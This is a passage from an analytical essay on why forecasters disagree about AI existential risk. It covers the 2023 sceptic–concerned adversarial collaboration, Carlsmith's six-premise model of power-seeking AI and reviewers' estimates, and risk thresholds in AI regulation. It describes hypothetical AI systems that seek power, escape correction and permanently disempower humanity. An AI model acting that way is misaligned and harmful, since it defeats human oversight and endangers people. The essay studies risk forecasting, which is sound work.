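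Concerned participants had also often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent with how some of them later changed their forecasts. Perhaps a broad change in public attitudes surprised them more than any single law would have. Still, the result is awkward for the method, because tests agreed in advance are useful only if people can predict what will change their minds.

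The choice of participants made large changes unlikely. The sceptics had already spent months in the XPT, which rewarded persuasive arguments, and had still forecast less than 1%, so their behaviour is little evidence of how an intelligent newcomer would respond. The concerned group doesn't represent AI experts in general either, since many of its members came through one funder's contacts and may have learned the subject from the same people. The organisers wanted participants who could explain their side well, which suits a debate but doesn't produce a representative sample.

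The two groups' preparation also differed. Critics of the XPT had suspected that superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worry, so the organisers asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on existential risk from AI. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The organisers describe no similar preparation in sceptical arguments for the concerned group. Given this preparation and the 80 hours the sceptics spent on the project, ignorance of the other side's case is a poor explanation for their low forecasts. Ignorance of sceptical arguments is harder to rule out for the concerned group, who spent 31 hours on the project, although some of them may have known those arguments already.

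The moderators weren't always neutral. In one forum exchange, a moderator gave the sceptic Blake several reasons why a powerful AI might want to eliminate humans quickly. The moderator said they were uncertain and wanted to test the idea, and their questions drew out Blake's reasoning, but they also acted as an extra advocate for the concerned side.

### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the researchers compared how each camp described itself with how the other camp described it. Both camps said that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for worry is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably get dangerous AI under control. Both said that concerned people think alignment is difficult, progress is fast, historical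 frequencies are a poor guide, and competition makes developers careless. Blake wrote part of the summary in the concerned side's voice, complaining about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The lists don't match completely. The concerned group argued that human survival would require many things to go *right*, but a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project pointed out that this argument is missing from the sceptics' summary. The sceptics' own list includes the argument that 2100 is too soon for AI capable of causing extinction. This argument isn't in the researchers' list of what concerned participants attributed to the sceptics, although one concerned participant praised the sceptics' point about the delay in adopting new technology.

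Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that a strong argument for concern is that people should take great care over extremely dangerous possibilities, even unlikely ones. That argument is about values, specifically when to act, and gives no reason to raise a forecast from 0.1% to 20%. So some sceptics apparently considered precaution one of the other side's best arguments, while the concerned participants mostly thought they were arguing that catastrophe was likely.

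Rosenberg and colleagues call all this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the summaries themselves and didn't ask participants during the project whether the other camp understood them. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group in general, rather than with its summaries specifically, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some said the other side had misunderstood them. A better check would be to mix each camp's summaries of its own case with those written by its opponents, and ask members of the camp to tell them apart.

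### Priors, standards of evidence or values

The camps still disagreed after they had learned to summarise each other's arguments, so the researchers looked for underlying disagreements that weren't specific to AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that complicated theories about the future rarely come true. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, and tended to think that more intelligent species often wipe out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humans will survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

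A concerned participant whom the researchers call Teshi described the difference as one between "default success" and "default failure". A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities, while a concerned forecaster does the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has four independent items and both people give every item a 50% chance. The sceptic gets a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned forecaster gets 94%. Asking them about single items can't explain the gap, because they would give the same answers. Each needs to show that the other's list is wrong. The concerned forecaster might argue that one failure would be enough to cause disaster, and the sceptic might argue that people would have several chances to correct it.

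Beliefs about how fast the world changes are empirical priors, meaning expectations people draw from other cases. Evidence can change them, as it did for the concerned participant who lowered their forecast after looking again at extinctions caused by humans. But history doesn't determine which cases resemble AI, and someone could choose the extinction of large mammals or the slow spread of electricity as the comparison because it supports the conclusion they want.

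Forecasters with priors this far apart can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the risk. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster at 25% agree that some event would be ten times as likely if AI were going to cause a catastrophe as otherwise. If the event happens, Bayes' rule takes the sceptic to about 1% and the concerned forecaster to 77%. The gap grows from 25 percentage points to 76, although both have updated correctly. Rosenberg and colleagues take the lack of convergence as evidence that the disagreement extends beyond facts about AI. They also note that participants got little new evidence from two months of discussion. If so, even people who disagreed only about AI would have had little reason to converge.

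How much to trust multi-step arguments is a question about standards of evidence, but it is also partly empirical. Blake supported the sceptics' standard with a list of failed alarms, including predictions of a "population bomb" and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Researchers could in principle count how often such arguments were right. They would have to include theoretical warnings that came true, and decide whether computers survived the year 2000 because the danger was exaggerated or because people had repaired them.

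Values could affect forecasts if a person's standard of evidence depends on which mistake they fear, as in Rudner's example of drugs and belt buckles. Someone who hates false alarms may demand a real-life demonstration before taking AI risk seriously, while someone who fears extinction may consider a plausible argument enough. Checking whether people keep the same standard on other subjects could help detect this. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's post argued that the concerned group's trust in long arguments counts as a worldview only if they apply it generally, and that otherwise it may be "special pleading". Likewise, a sceptic who rejects a five-step argument for disaster should be equally doubtful of a five-step argument that AI will cure most diseases. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to study whether the difference between the groups persists in other debates,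 but the 2023 project covered only AI.

Another commenter suggested that the difference may come from the positions themselves. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain, in several steps, how it would come about. Someone replied that this was true but doesn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. The same person added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That may understate what superforecasters have at stake, since they owe their reputation partly to staying calm when others predict dramatic change.

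Moral philosophy also came into the forecasts more directly. Blake doubted that a superintelligent AI would roam the universe obsessed with acquiring resources, since the most intelligent beings on Earth don't seem to be like that. The moderator answered that almost any purpose requires energy, so humans would be safe only if the AI actively wanted to protect them. The moderator suggested that this might happen if some form of moral realism is true, meaning roughly that there are moral facts an intelligent being could discover. A forecaster's view of ethics can therefore properly affect their probability of extinction. Such a view is separate from a judgement of how bad extinction would be, because Blake could expect intelligent beings to be kind and still consider extinction just as terrible.

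Rosenberg and colleagues don't claim to know why the camps reason differently. They mention professional training, personality and social incentives, and say that "potentially non-epistemic factors" such as motivated reasoning may play a part. The sceptics met deadlines more reliably and spent longer on each question, which may mean they are more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group is more open to new experience. The researchers measured neither trait and didn't ask participants to rate how bad each outcome would be, so the results don't show whether values explain any of the remaining gap.

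### Disagreement without convergence

A defender of the method can reply that it was never likely to convert anyone. Kahneman, who helped to make the method known, said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "People don't change their minds." *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave complicated answers. One scholar in the last group said the work had shown when a collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does. These scholars were describing their own projects from memory, and some may have wanted to justify the effort. But the reply is fair, since people can learn where they disagree without coming to agree more.

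The 2023 project weakened two plausible explanations for the disagreement, that sceptics didn't expect powerful AI this century and that they had never heard the arguments for worry. Much of the disagreement seems to concern whether advanced AI would develop goals that lead it to kill people. Sceptics said that such goals are a small fraction of the goals an AI might have. Concerned participants answered that very different goals would all give an AI reasons to take resources and remove threats. A funder who wants to reduce the disagreement should therefore fund research on how AI systems come to have goals before paying for another forecast of economic growth.

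Participants disagreed so much within each camp that the researchers think they may have measured many sets of views, which two summaries can't fully represent. The project also completed only the first half of the method. Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on their tests and then ran them, but the 2023 forecasters chose questions about events up to 2030, so most of the answers that would test any promises to update are still to come. Because the published forecasts appear under aliases, outsiders won't be able to tell who has kept such promises, which weakens the reputational incentive to keep them.

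### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

A later joint project involved people who had publicly argued for opposing views. The AI 2027 team, which published a scenario of rapid progress, expects AI to transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", expect gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. In July 2025, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown's CSET, where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, then brought the two sides together and drafted a statement that both revised until they accepted it.

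*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which the two teams agreed, including forecasts and recommendations. Both teams thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that a secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous. Both held that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, and that developers should be open about their safety measures and accept independent audits.

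Some of this agreement may come from the wording. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance and someone who gives it a 90% chance can both agree that it is "possible", and *Common Ground* attaches no probabilities to its shared forecasts. It does give dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. All the authors thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon and thought people would still outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

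The authors' agreement on policy doesn't show that their forecasts of catastrophe are close. An independent audit, for example, helps against both a rogue superintelligence and an ordinary faulty product.

These authors' disagreement also differs from that of the 2023 camps, who both expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about what it would do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the world will not be normal if strong AGI arrives within a decade, but they doubt it will arrive that soon. They think nobody can build such a system entirely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from contact with the real world, which limits the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome such limits, so its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic".

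*Common Ground* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This comes close to an agreed test, but AI can take over parts of AI research one at a time, and the statement doesn't specify how much of the work it must do, or how much faster progress must become, to count as recursive self-improvement. In November 2025, the two sides said they were still working together on measurements that would distinguish their two predicted futures in advance.

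## Risk models that keep probability and valuation apart

People who argue face to face may discover that they value an outcome differently, but discussion alone doesn't include those values in a calculation. A risk model can include them by recording how bad an outcome would be separately from how likely it is, so that nobody has to raise the probability to make their concern count.

### A dispute about bullets

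In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets with hollow-point bullets, which they expected to stop attackers more reliably. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-point bullets caused much worse injuries. Both sides turned to ballistics experts and argued about which bullet was better, a question that mixes what a bullet does with what people want from it.

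The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), split the question in two. The dispute involved three effects: how well a bullet stops someone from shooting back, how badly it injures them, and how much it endangers bystanders. Experts rated 80 bullets on each effect without recommending any of them. Officials decided how much each effect should count, without judging any bullets. A formula then combined the two sets of judgments:

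score = w1 × stopping effectiveness + w2 × mildness of injury + w3 × safety of bystanders

The experts rated the bullets, and the officials set the weights (w1, w2 and w3). Using equal weights, Hammond and Adelman found a hollow-point bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one, injured them less and put bystanders in less danger. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

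Because this bullet was better on all three effects, it would have scored higher than the old one with any positive weights. The weights mattered only for choosing among the other candidates. The two sides had argued as if a bullet that stopped people better had to injure them more, but the experts' ratings showed that this wasn't always so.

The method suited Denver because laboratories could test the bullets and the experts were rating a fixed list of existing products. Nobody had to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. The parties also agreed on which three effects to consider, which was itself a value judgment. None of this holds for an AI catastrophe, for which there is no list of possible futures with measurements for each.

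### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) presents a model that partly separates probability from valuation. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

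| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
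| 5. AI systems permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises concern what people build, what they have reason to build and what the systems then do. The sixth concerns whether the result counts as an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Judging this requires a view about which futures are valuable. Carlsmith also invites readers to substitute their own definition, so two people who give different answers may be answering different questions.

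Without the last premise, the model gives a 5.4% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. With the last premise at 50%, the result is 2.7%. A reader who saw only that someone's estimate had fallen from 5.1% to 2.7% couldn't tell whether that person had learned something about AI or had come to see a world controlled by AI as less bad.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. A change to the last premise can't explain the increase, because even certainty about that premise would raise the original total only to 5.4%. He must have raised his probabilities for the events in the other premises, or for scenarios that the premises leave out.

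His uncertainty about the events also affects the total much more than the last premise does. When he entered low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

The five event premises also involve some value judgments. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel wrote that he was unsure which outcomes count as permanent disempowerment. For example, he could see a case either way for the world imagined in economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which is run by computer emulations of human minds. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations count as human and, if they don't, on how far humans intended the change. If emulations gained power through voluntary trades, but most humans would not have wanted the result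 on reflection, he would call it an edge case. So the fifth premise depends partly on what counts as consent, like the exception for digital humans in the 2023 project's definition. Garfinkel said this vagueness was one reason he found it hard to give a probability at all.

### Where reviewers parted from him

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report. The superforecasters made their forecasts separately, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Twelve other people reviewed the report. The last column leaves out two of them because Nate Soares merged several premises and an anonymous computer scientist gave ambiguous answers.

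| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Ten other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 10–90% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20–90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1–80% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10–95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5–95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50–98% (nine answers) |
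| Overall | 5% | 1% | 0.00002–65% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first three premises gives a 42% chance that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find it much harder to make them safe than to make them look safe. Carlsmith's figure is 21%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was still lower than his, because they thought people would probably prevent great damage and would almost certainly stop it from growing into a takeover. The largest difference was over whether such damage would grow into a takeover, which Carlsmith considered eight times as likely as they did.

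The 2023 adversarial collaboration showed a similar pattern, in which both camps expected powerful AI but disagreed about what would follow. A funder who wants to narrow the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters could therefore achieve much more by supporting research on whether people can contain a misbehaving AI system than another study of when APS systems will arrive.

The last premise explains some of the difference in the totals. The product of all six premises' probabilities is about 25 times as large for Carlsmith as for the superforecasters, and about 10 times as large without the last premise. The gap stays at 4.9 percentage points, though, because the superforecasters' product is close to zero either way.

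### What the answers to the last premise mean

The superforecasters' 40% could reflect optimism about how AI systems would behave after taking power or a different view of which outcomes are bad. Suppose Smith and Jones agree completely about what would happen.

| Future after AI has permanently taken power | Probability | Smith calls it a catastrophe | Jones calls it a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
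| No conscious being survives | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious AI systems flourish, and humans have no say | 55% | Yes | No |
| AI rules, but does what most humans would have asked for | 5% | No | No |
| Answer to the last premise | | 95% | 40% |

Smith gives Carlsmith's answer and Jones gives the superforecasters', although they have identical expectations. But two people with the same values could also give these answers, if one expected AI to leave no conscious being alive in 95% of cases and the other in 40%. Good Judgment collected one number for this premise, so we can't tell from the medians whether the answers differ because of values or expectations.

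The other reviewers' objections include both predictions and value judgments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who answered 50%, predicted that AI systems that escape correction would probably have values that are only slightly wrong. He also thought that those values might be better than human ones, which requires a standard for comparing them. Christian Tarsney, who answered 80%, made a moral judgment about the same event. He found it plausible that in some of these scenarios humans wrongly refused to give the AI systems power.

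Some of the disagreement is philosophical but isn't about what anyone wants. Some people may expect a good outcome because they believe all very intelligent beings come to recognise what is right and act on it. Carlsmith rejects this, arguing that an AI programmed to lose at chess won't begin to see that it ought to win as it becomes more intelligent. Other people may hope that AI systems will be conscious and happy by default. Nobody knows how to settle the factual question of whether they would be conscious, and how much their happiness would make up for humanity's loss of control is a question of value.

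Reviewers' answers to this premise also had little to do with how dangerous they thought AI was. David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002% and Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of AI 2027, put it at 65%, but both gave the last premise 98%. A survey of overall risk alone would not have shown that they agreed about how to judge a permanent loss of control but disagreed about whether it would happen.

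After seeing the superforecasters' results, Carlsmith said that the last premise seemed largely a matter of ethics and philosophy, so he was less willing to defer to them on it. That seems right, since a good record of predicting elections or prices doesn't show that someone can judge the worth of a civilisation of machines. But this is no reason to ignore their 5% estimate for disempowerment. Readers could take the superforecasters' product for the first five premises, about 0.5%, and multiply it by their own probability for the sixth.

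A better model would stop at the fifth premise and then list the possible outcomes. In the example, Carlsmith's 5.4% would divide into about 2.2% for the loss of all conscious life, 3% for a flourishing civilisation of machines and 0.3% for an obedient ruler. Each reader could then rate how bad each outcome would be, multiply that rating by the outcome's probability and add up the results. This would be Denver's formula with probabilities in place of the experts' ratings. Readers could also express the view that the machine civilisation would be half as bad as the loss of all conscious life, which they can't do when asked only whether it counts as a catastrophe.

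### Does the form of the argument decide the total?

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, thinks dividing the argument into six steps made Carlsmith's estimate much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step. Someone who gives each of n steps about 50% will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares suspected the same bias in himself, because he got 77% from a three-premise version of the argument and 69% from all six.

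The mistake he describes comes from failing to update on earlier steps. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will handle AI incompetently. If they do, each of three disasters has a 90% chance, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each disaster on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the first disaster is strong evidence of incompetence, so the second has an 82% chance once the first has happened, and the third has an 89% chance after both. The correct probability of all three is about 36%.

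Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. His report includes the three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, because he adjusted his numbers to be consistent across the versions and admitted he was already used to thinking in six steps.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims require many things to happen and deserve a very low probability, such as the claim that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Combining the steps to avoid multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake. A good model divides an argument where the uncertainties are separate. If one cause, such as incompetent government, would make several steps more likely, the model should include it as a premise. He doubted that there were many such causes here, since the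 difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with how soon APS systems arrive. But he said he was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be one that can't stop it.

Soares also wanted Carlsmith to write out what survival requires, as concerned participants did in the 2023 project. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy (75%), and a competent research community (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. If it had even a 20% chance when at least one was missing, the total would rise to 38%.

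The reviews offer some evidence that splitting the risk into premises changes the estimate. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. Because these are medians, the gap doesn't prove that any one forecaster was inconsistent. But a gap also appears within one person's answers. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. He may have been counting catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

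The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related objection. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some AI system will disempower humanity, but Lifland thought they should ask how the world could reach a state in which no such system ever will. He compared this to a board game, where good players aim for positions that will probably win. The difference matters most when many groups can build dangerous AI. Suppose 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a system that could take over. A reader who pictures only one group sees a 5% risk, but the chance that at least one group loses control is 64%. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%.

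Carlsmith replied that asking about the best outcomes would bring in too many other issues, including human misuse of AI, disasters unrelated to AI and futures that are merely mediocre. He agreed that his report could have emphasized more the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. Lifland accepted that his approach would be harder to carry out, but thought people could ask which states are stable without asking which are ideal.

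Lifland's approach needs that distinction to keep values out of the forecast. "No developer can deploy a system capable of taking over" describes an event that people with different values could forecast. Forecasting Lifland's ultimate goal, in which aligned AI systems fill the universe with value, would require a judgement about what is valuable. Forecasters can also let their values in through the form of the model, where the influence is hard to notice. They can lower the total probability of catastrophe by adding conditions for catastrophe, or raise it by adding conditions for survival, while each individual probability looks reasonable.

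### How much risk is too much

To act on a forecast, people also need a tolerance, which is the highest probability of the outcome they would accept in exchange for the benefits. (This is the threshold C/L, with the lost benefits as the cost.) Suppose four people are deciding whether a company should release a new AI system. Two put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and two at 0.5%. In each pair, one person would tolerate a 0.1% chance and the other 2%.

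| | Strict tolerance (0.1%) | Lax tolerance (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| High credence (10%) | Don't release | Don't release |
| Low credence (0.5%) | Don't release | Release |

Three of the four oppose the release, including one whose credence is a twentieth of the others'. A poll on whether to release the system would therefore be a poor measure of how dangerous people think it is. If the company found a safeguard that cut everyone's estimate to a tenth, only the person with high credence and strict tolerance would still object. The other two would drop their objections for different reasons. One has a high credence, but the new estimate of 1% would be within their lenient tolerance of 2%. The other has a strict tolerance of 0.1%, but their estimate would now be only 0.05%.

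Some sceptics in the 2023 project seem to belong in the strict column. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another objected to calling the other camp "risk-concerned" because he considered himself concerned too. Someone who calls 1% high may not think the same of 0.12%, the sceptics' median. But a third participant described the overall risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes", so even a low forecast exceeded that person's tolerance.

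Blake's view that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity makes sense when there are only two options, such as whether or not to allow a system's release. It is harder to defend when governments can choose how much to do. A measure that halves the risk lowers it by 12.5 percentage points if it starts at 25%, but by only half a point if it starts at 1%. Someone might reasonably pay for a very expensive measure at 25% and only for cheaper ones at 1%. So the exact probability can still matter to people who agree that both risks are too high.

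### Thresholds in proposals and rules

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose that companies write down how much risk is too much. A *risk threshold* might limit how much an AI system can increase the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Many companies instead use *capability thresholds*, which describe the abilities that would lead them to restrict a system or add safeguards.

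A simple model shows how probability and valuation are connected. Suppose terrorists attempt two attacks of a certain kind each year, and each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success without AI. A regulator decides that an AI system may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. The chance of success per attempt can then rise to 0.1%, so the company must not release a system that more than doubles attackers' chances. If the regulator would accept 0.2 points, the system could triple their chances. Security experts can estimate the number of attempts and the chances of success without knowing the regulator's limit, and the regulator can change the limit without asking for new estimates.

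Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because they are defined directly in terms of what people care about, but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds for now. They also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company gets much of the profit from a risky system and bears only a small part of the harm, so it may tolerate more risk than the public would.

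Current rules only partly separate analysing a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to analyse the most serious risks and then, under a separate commitment, to decide whether those risks are acceptable. But developers write the acceptance criteria themselves, mainly in terms of capabilities. Under the commitments made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by observable quantities, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, and requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their capability thresholds. None of the three sets a maximum acceptable probability.

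The estimating step is also unfinished. Jackson and colleagues point out that these rules call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The European code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what that is. Nuclear engineers have had such methods since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which divided a reactor accident into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. They could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has thought of. A limit of one in 10,000 is of little use if two competent teams could estimate the same risk at one in 100 and one in a million.

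Some governance proposals draw a red line instead of estimating probabilities, as the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons do. According to Jackson and colleagues, such bans treat certain risks as intolerable in themselves, not as risks to be reduced to an acceptable level. A red line makes a valuation explicit, but its supporters must still specify which systems or actions it covers. If they choose a capability because they think it would probably lead to disaster, that choice hides both their forecast and their tolerance for risk. A capability threshold published without its underlying risk threshold has the same problem. A critic who thinks it is too high can't tell whether the company considers an attack unlikely or is willing to accept a likely one.

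## Testing whether values drive the disagreement

A method that keeps values out of a forecast can narrow a disagreement only if values helped to cause it. Suppose a worried group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group puts it at 1%. A method that reduces this 24-point gap to 21 points has worked perfectly if values accounted for 3 points of it, but has mostly failed if they accounted for 20. Judging a method by the gap it leaves therefore requires a separate estimate of how much values contributed.

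Values may contribute little to the disagreement. The camps of 2023 differed about how fast the world changes and how far to trust long arguments, and the economists surveyed in 2025–26 disagreed mostly about what a given level of AI would do to growth. If people disagree about cause and effect, a method can successfully separate probabilities from values without changing either side's forecasts. But neither project measured how much participants cared about the outcomes, so the evidence on values has to come from elsewhere.

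### Sorting the reasons people give

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. The revised version of September 2026 covers episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their results and made the final decision. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks of AI and labelled each supporting premise as one of five types.

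| Type of premise | Example from a guest |
|---|---|
| Factual | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | If some AI systems go rogue, good ones can stop them |
| Definitional | Controlling a superintelligence forever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine |
| Evaluative | Real human interaction is better than interaction with AI |

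The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The researchers looked for the premises that clashed in each pair, and called a clash a *root* disagreement if settling the other clashes would not resolve it.

The table compares the types of root disagreement with the types of premise the speakers used. If they disagreed equally often about every type of premise, the two columns for each topic would match.

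| Type | Existential risk: roots | Existential risk: premises | AI companionship: roots | AI companionship: premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 24.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 6.9% | 34.2% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk were about causal claims or forecasts, and a ninth were about values. Values and definitions mattered more when guests discussed whether AI can replace human relationships. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her results, but he considered human company better in itself.

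The contrast between the topics is less certain than it looks in the table. The companionship results come from only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Guests also used more evaluative premises on that topic, which gave them more to disagree about. On companionship, the share of evaluative roots was 4 percentage points higher than the share of evaluative premises (95% confidence interval −9 to +17). On existential risk, it was 5.4 points lower. The difference between the topics is therefore 9.4 points, with a standard error of roughly 6.7 calculated from the published standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

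### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs sets the AI researcher Yann LeCun against the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling a superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found three root disagreements:

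- **Forecast:** whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
- **Causal:** whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent.
- **Factual:** whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

Four further disagreements followed from the forecast. One was about whether AI is more like the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades, or the perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build.

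Koçak and his co-authors conclude that the disagreement isn't a clash of values, since both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. Their breakdown is useful because researchers could study each of the three questions. But the second and third both depend on Yampolskiy's premise that an existential disaster allows no second chance, so they may be less independent than their labels make them seem.

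The labels may also have missed a disagreement about values. A person could accept that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and still think the remaining risk small enough to take. How small it has to be depends on the threshold C/L, which the models didn't extract for either man. Yampolskiy also makes a stronger claim than this, so tolerance for risk may explain some of the dispute but can't explain all of it.

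### What the labels can miss

To check part of the models' output, two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 summaries of guests' remarks, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the first round, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. After the researchers revised the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found no invented content.

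This is good evidence that the models reported the arguments faithfully, but not that they classified the disagreements correctly, because the students didn't check the classifications. When both models found the same clash over existential risk, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time, but they could share the same mistakes.

Values are easy to miss because speakers often leave them unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises, compared with about 9% of the factual ones. They assumed that each speaker meant to give a coherent argument and supplied the premises it lacked. The researchers argue that this avoids mistaking silence for agreement. However, an argument that AI will kill everyone needs only the evaluative premise that extinction is bad, which nearly everyone accepts. The models would attribute that premise to both Smith and Jones, even if Smith rates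 the loss five times as high as Jones does.

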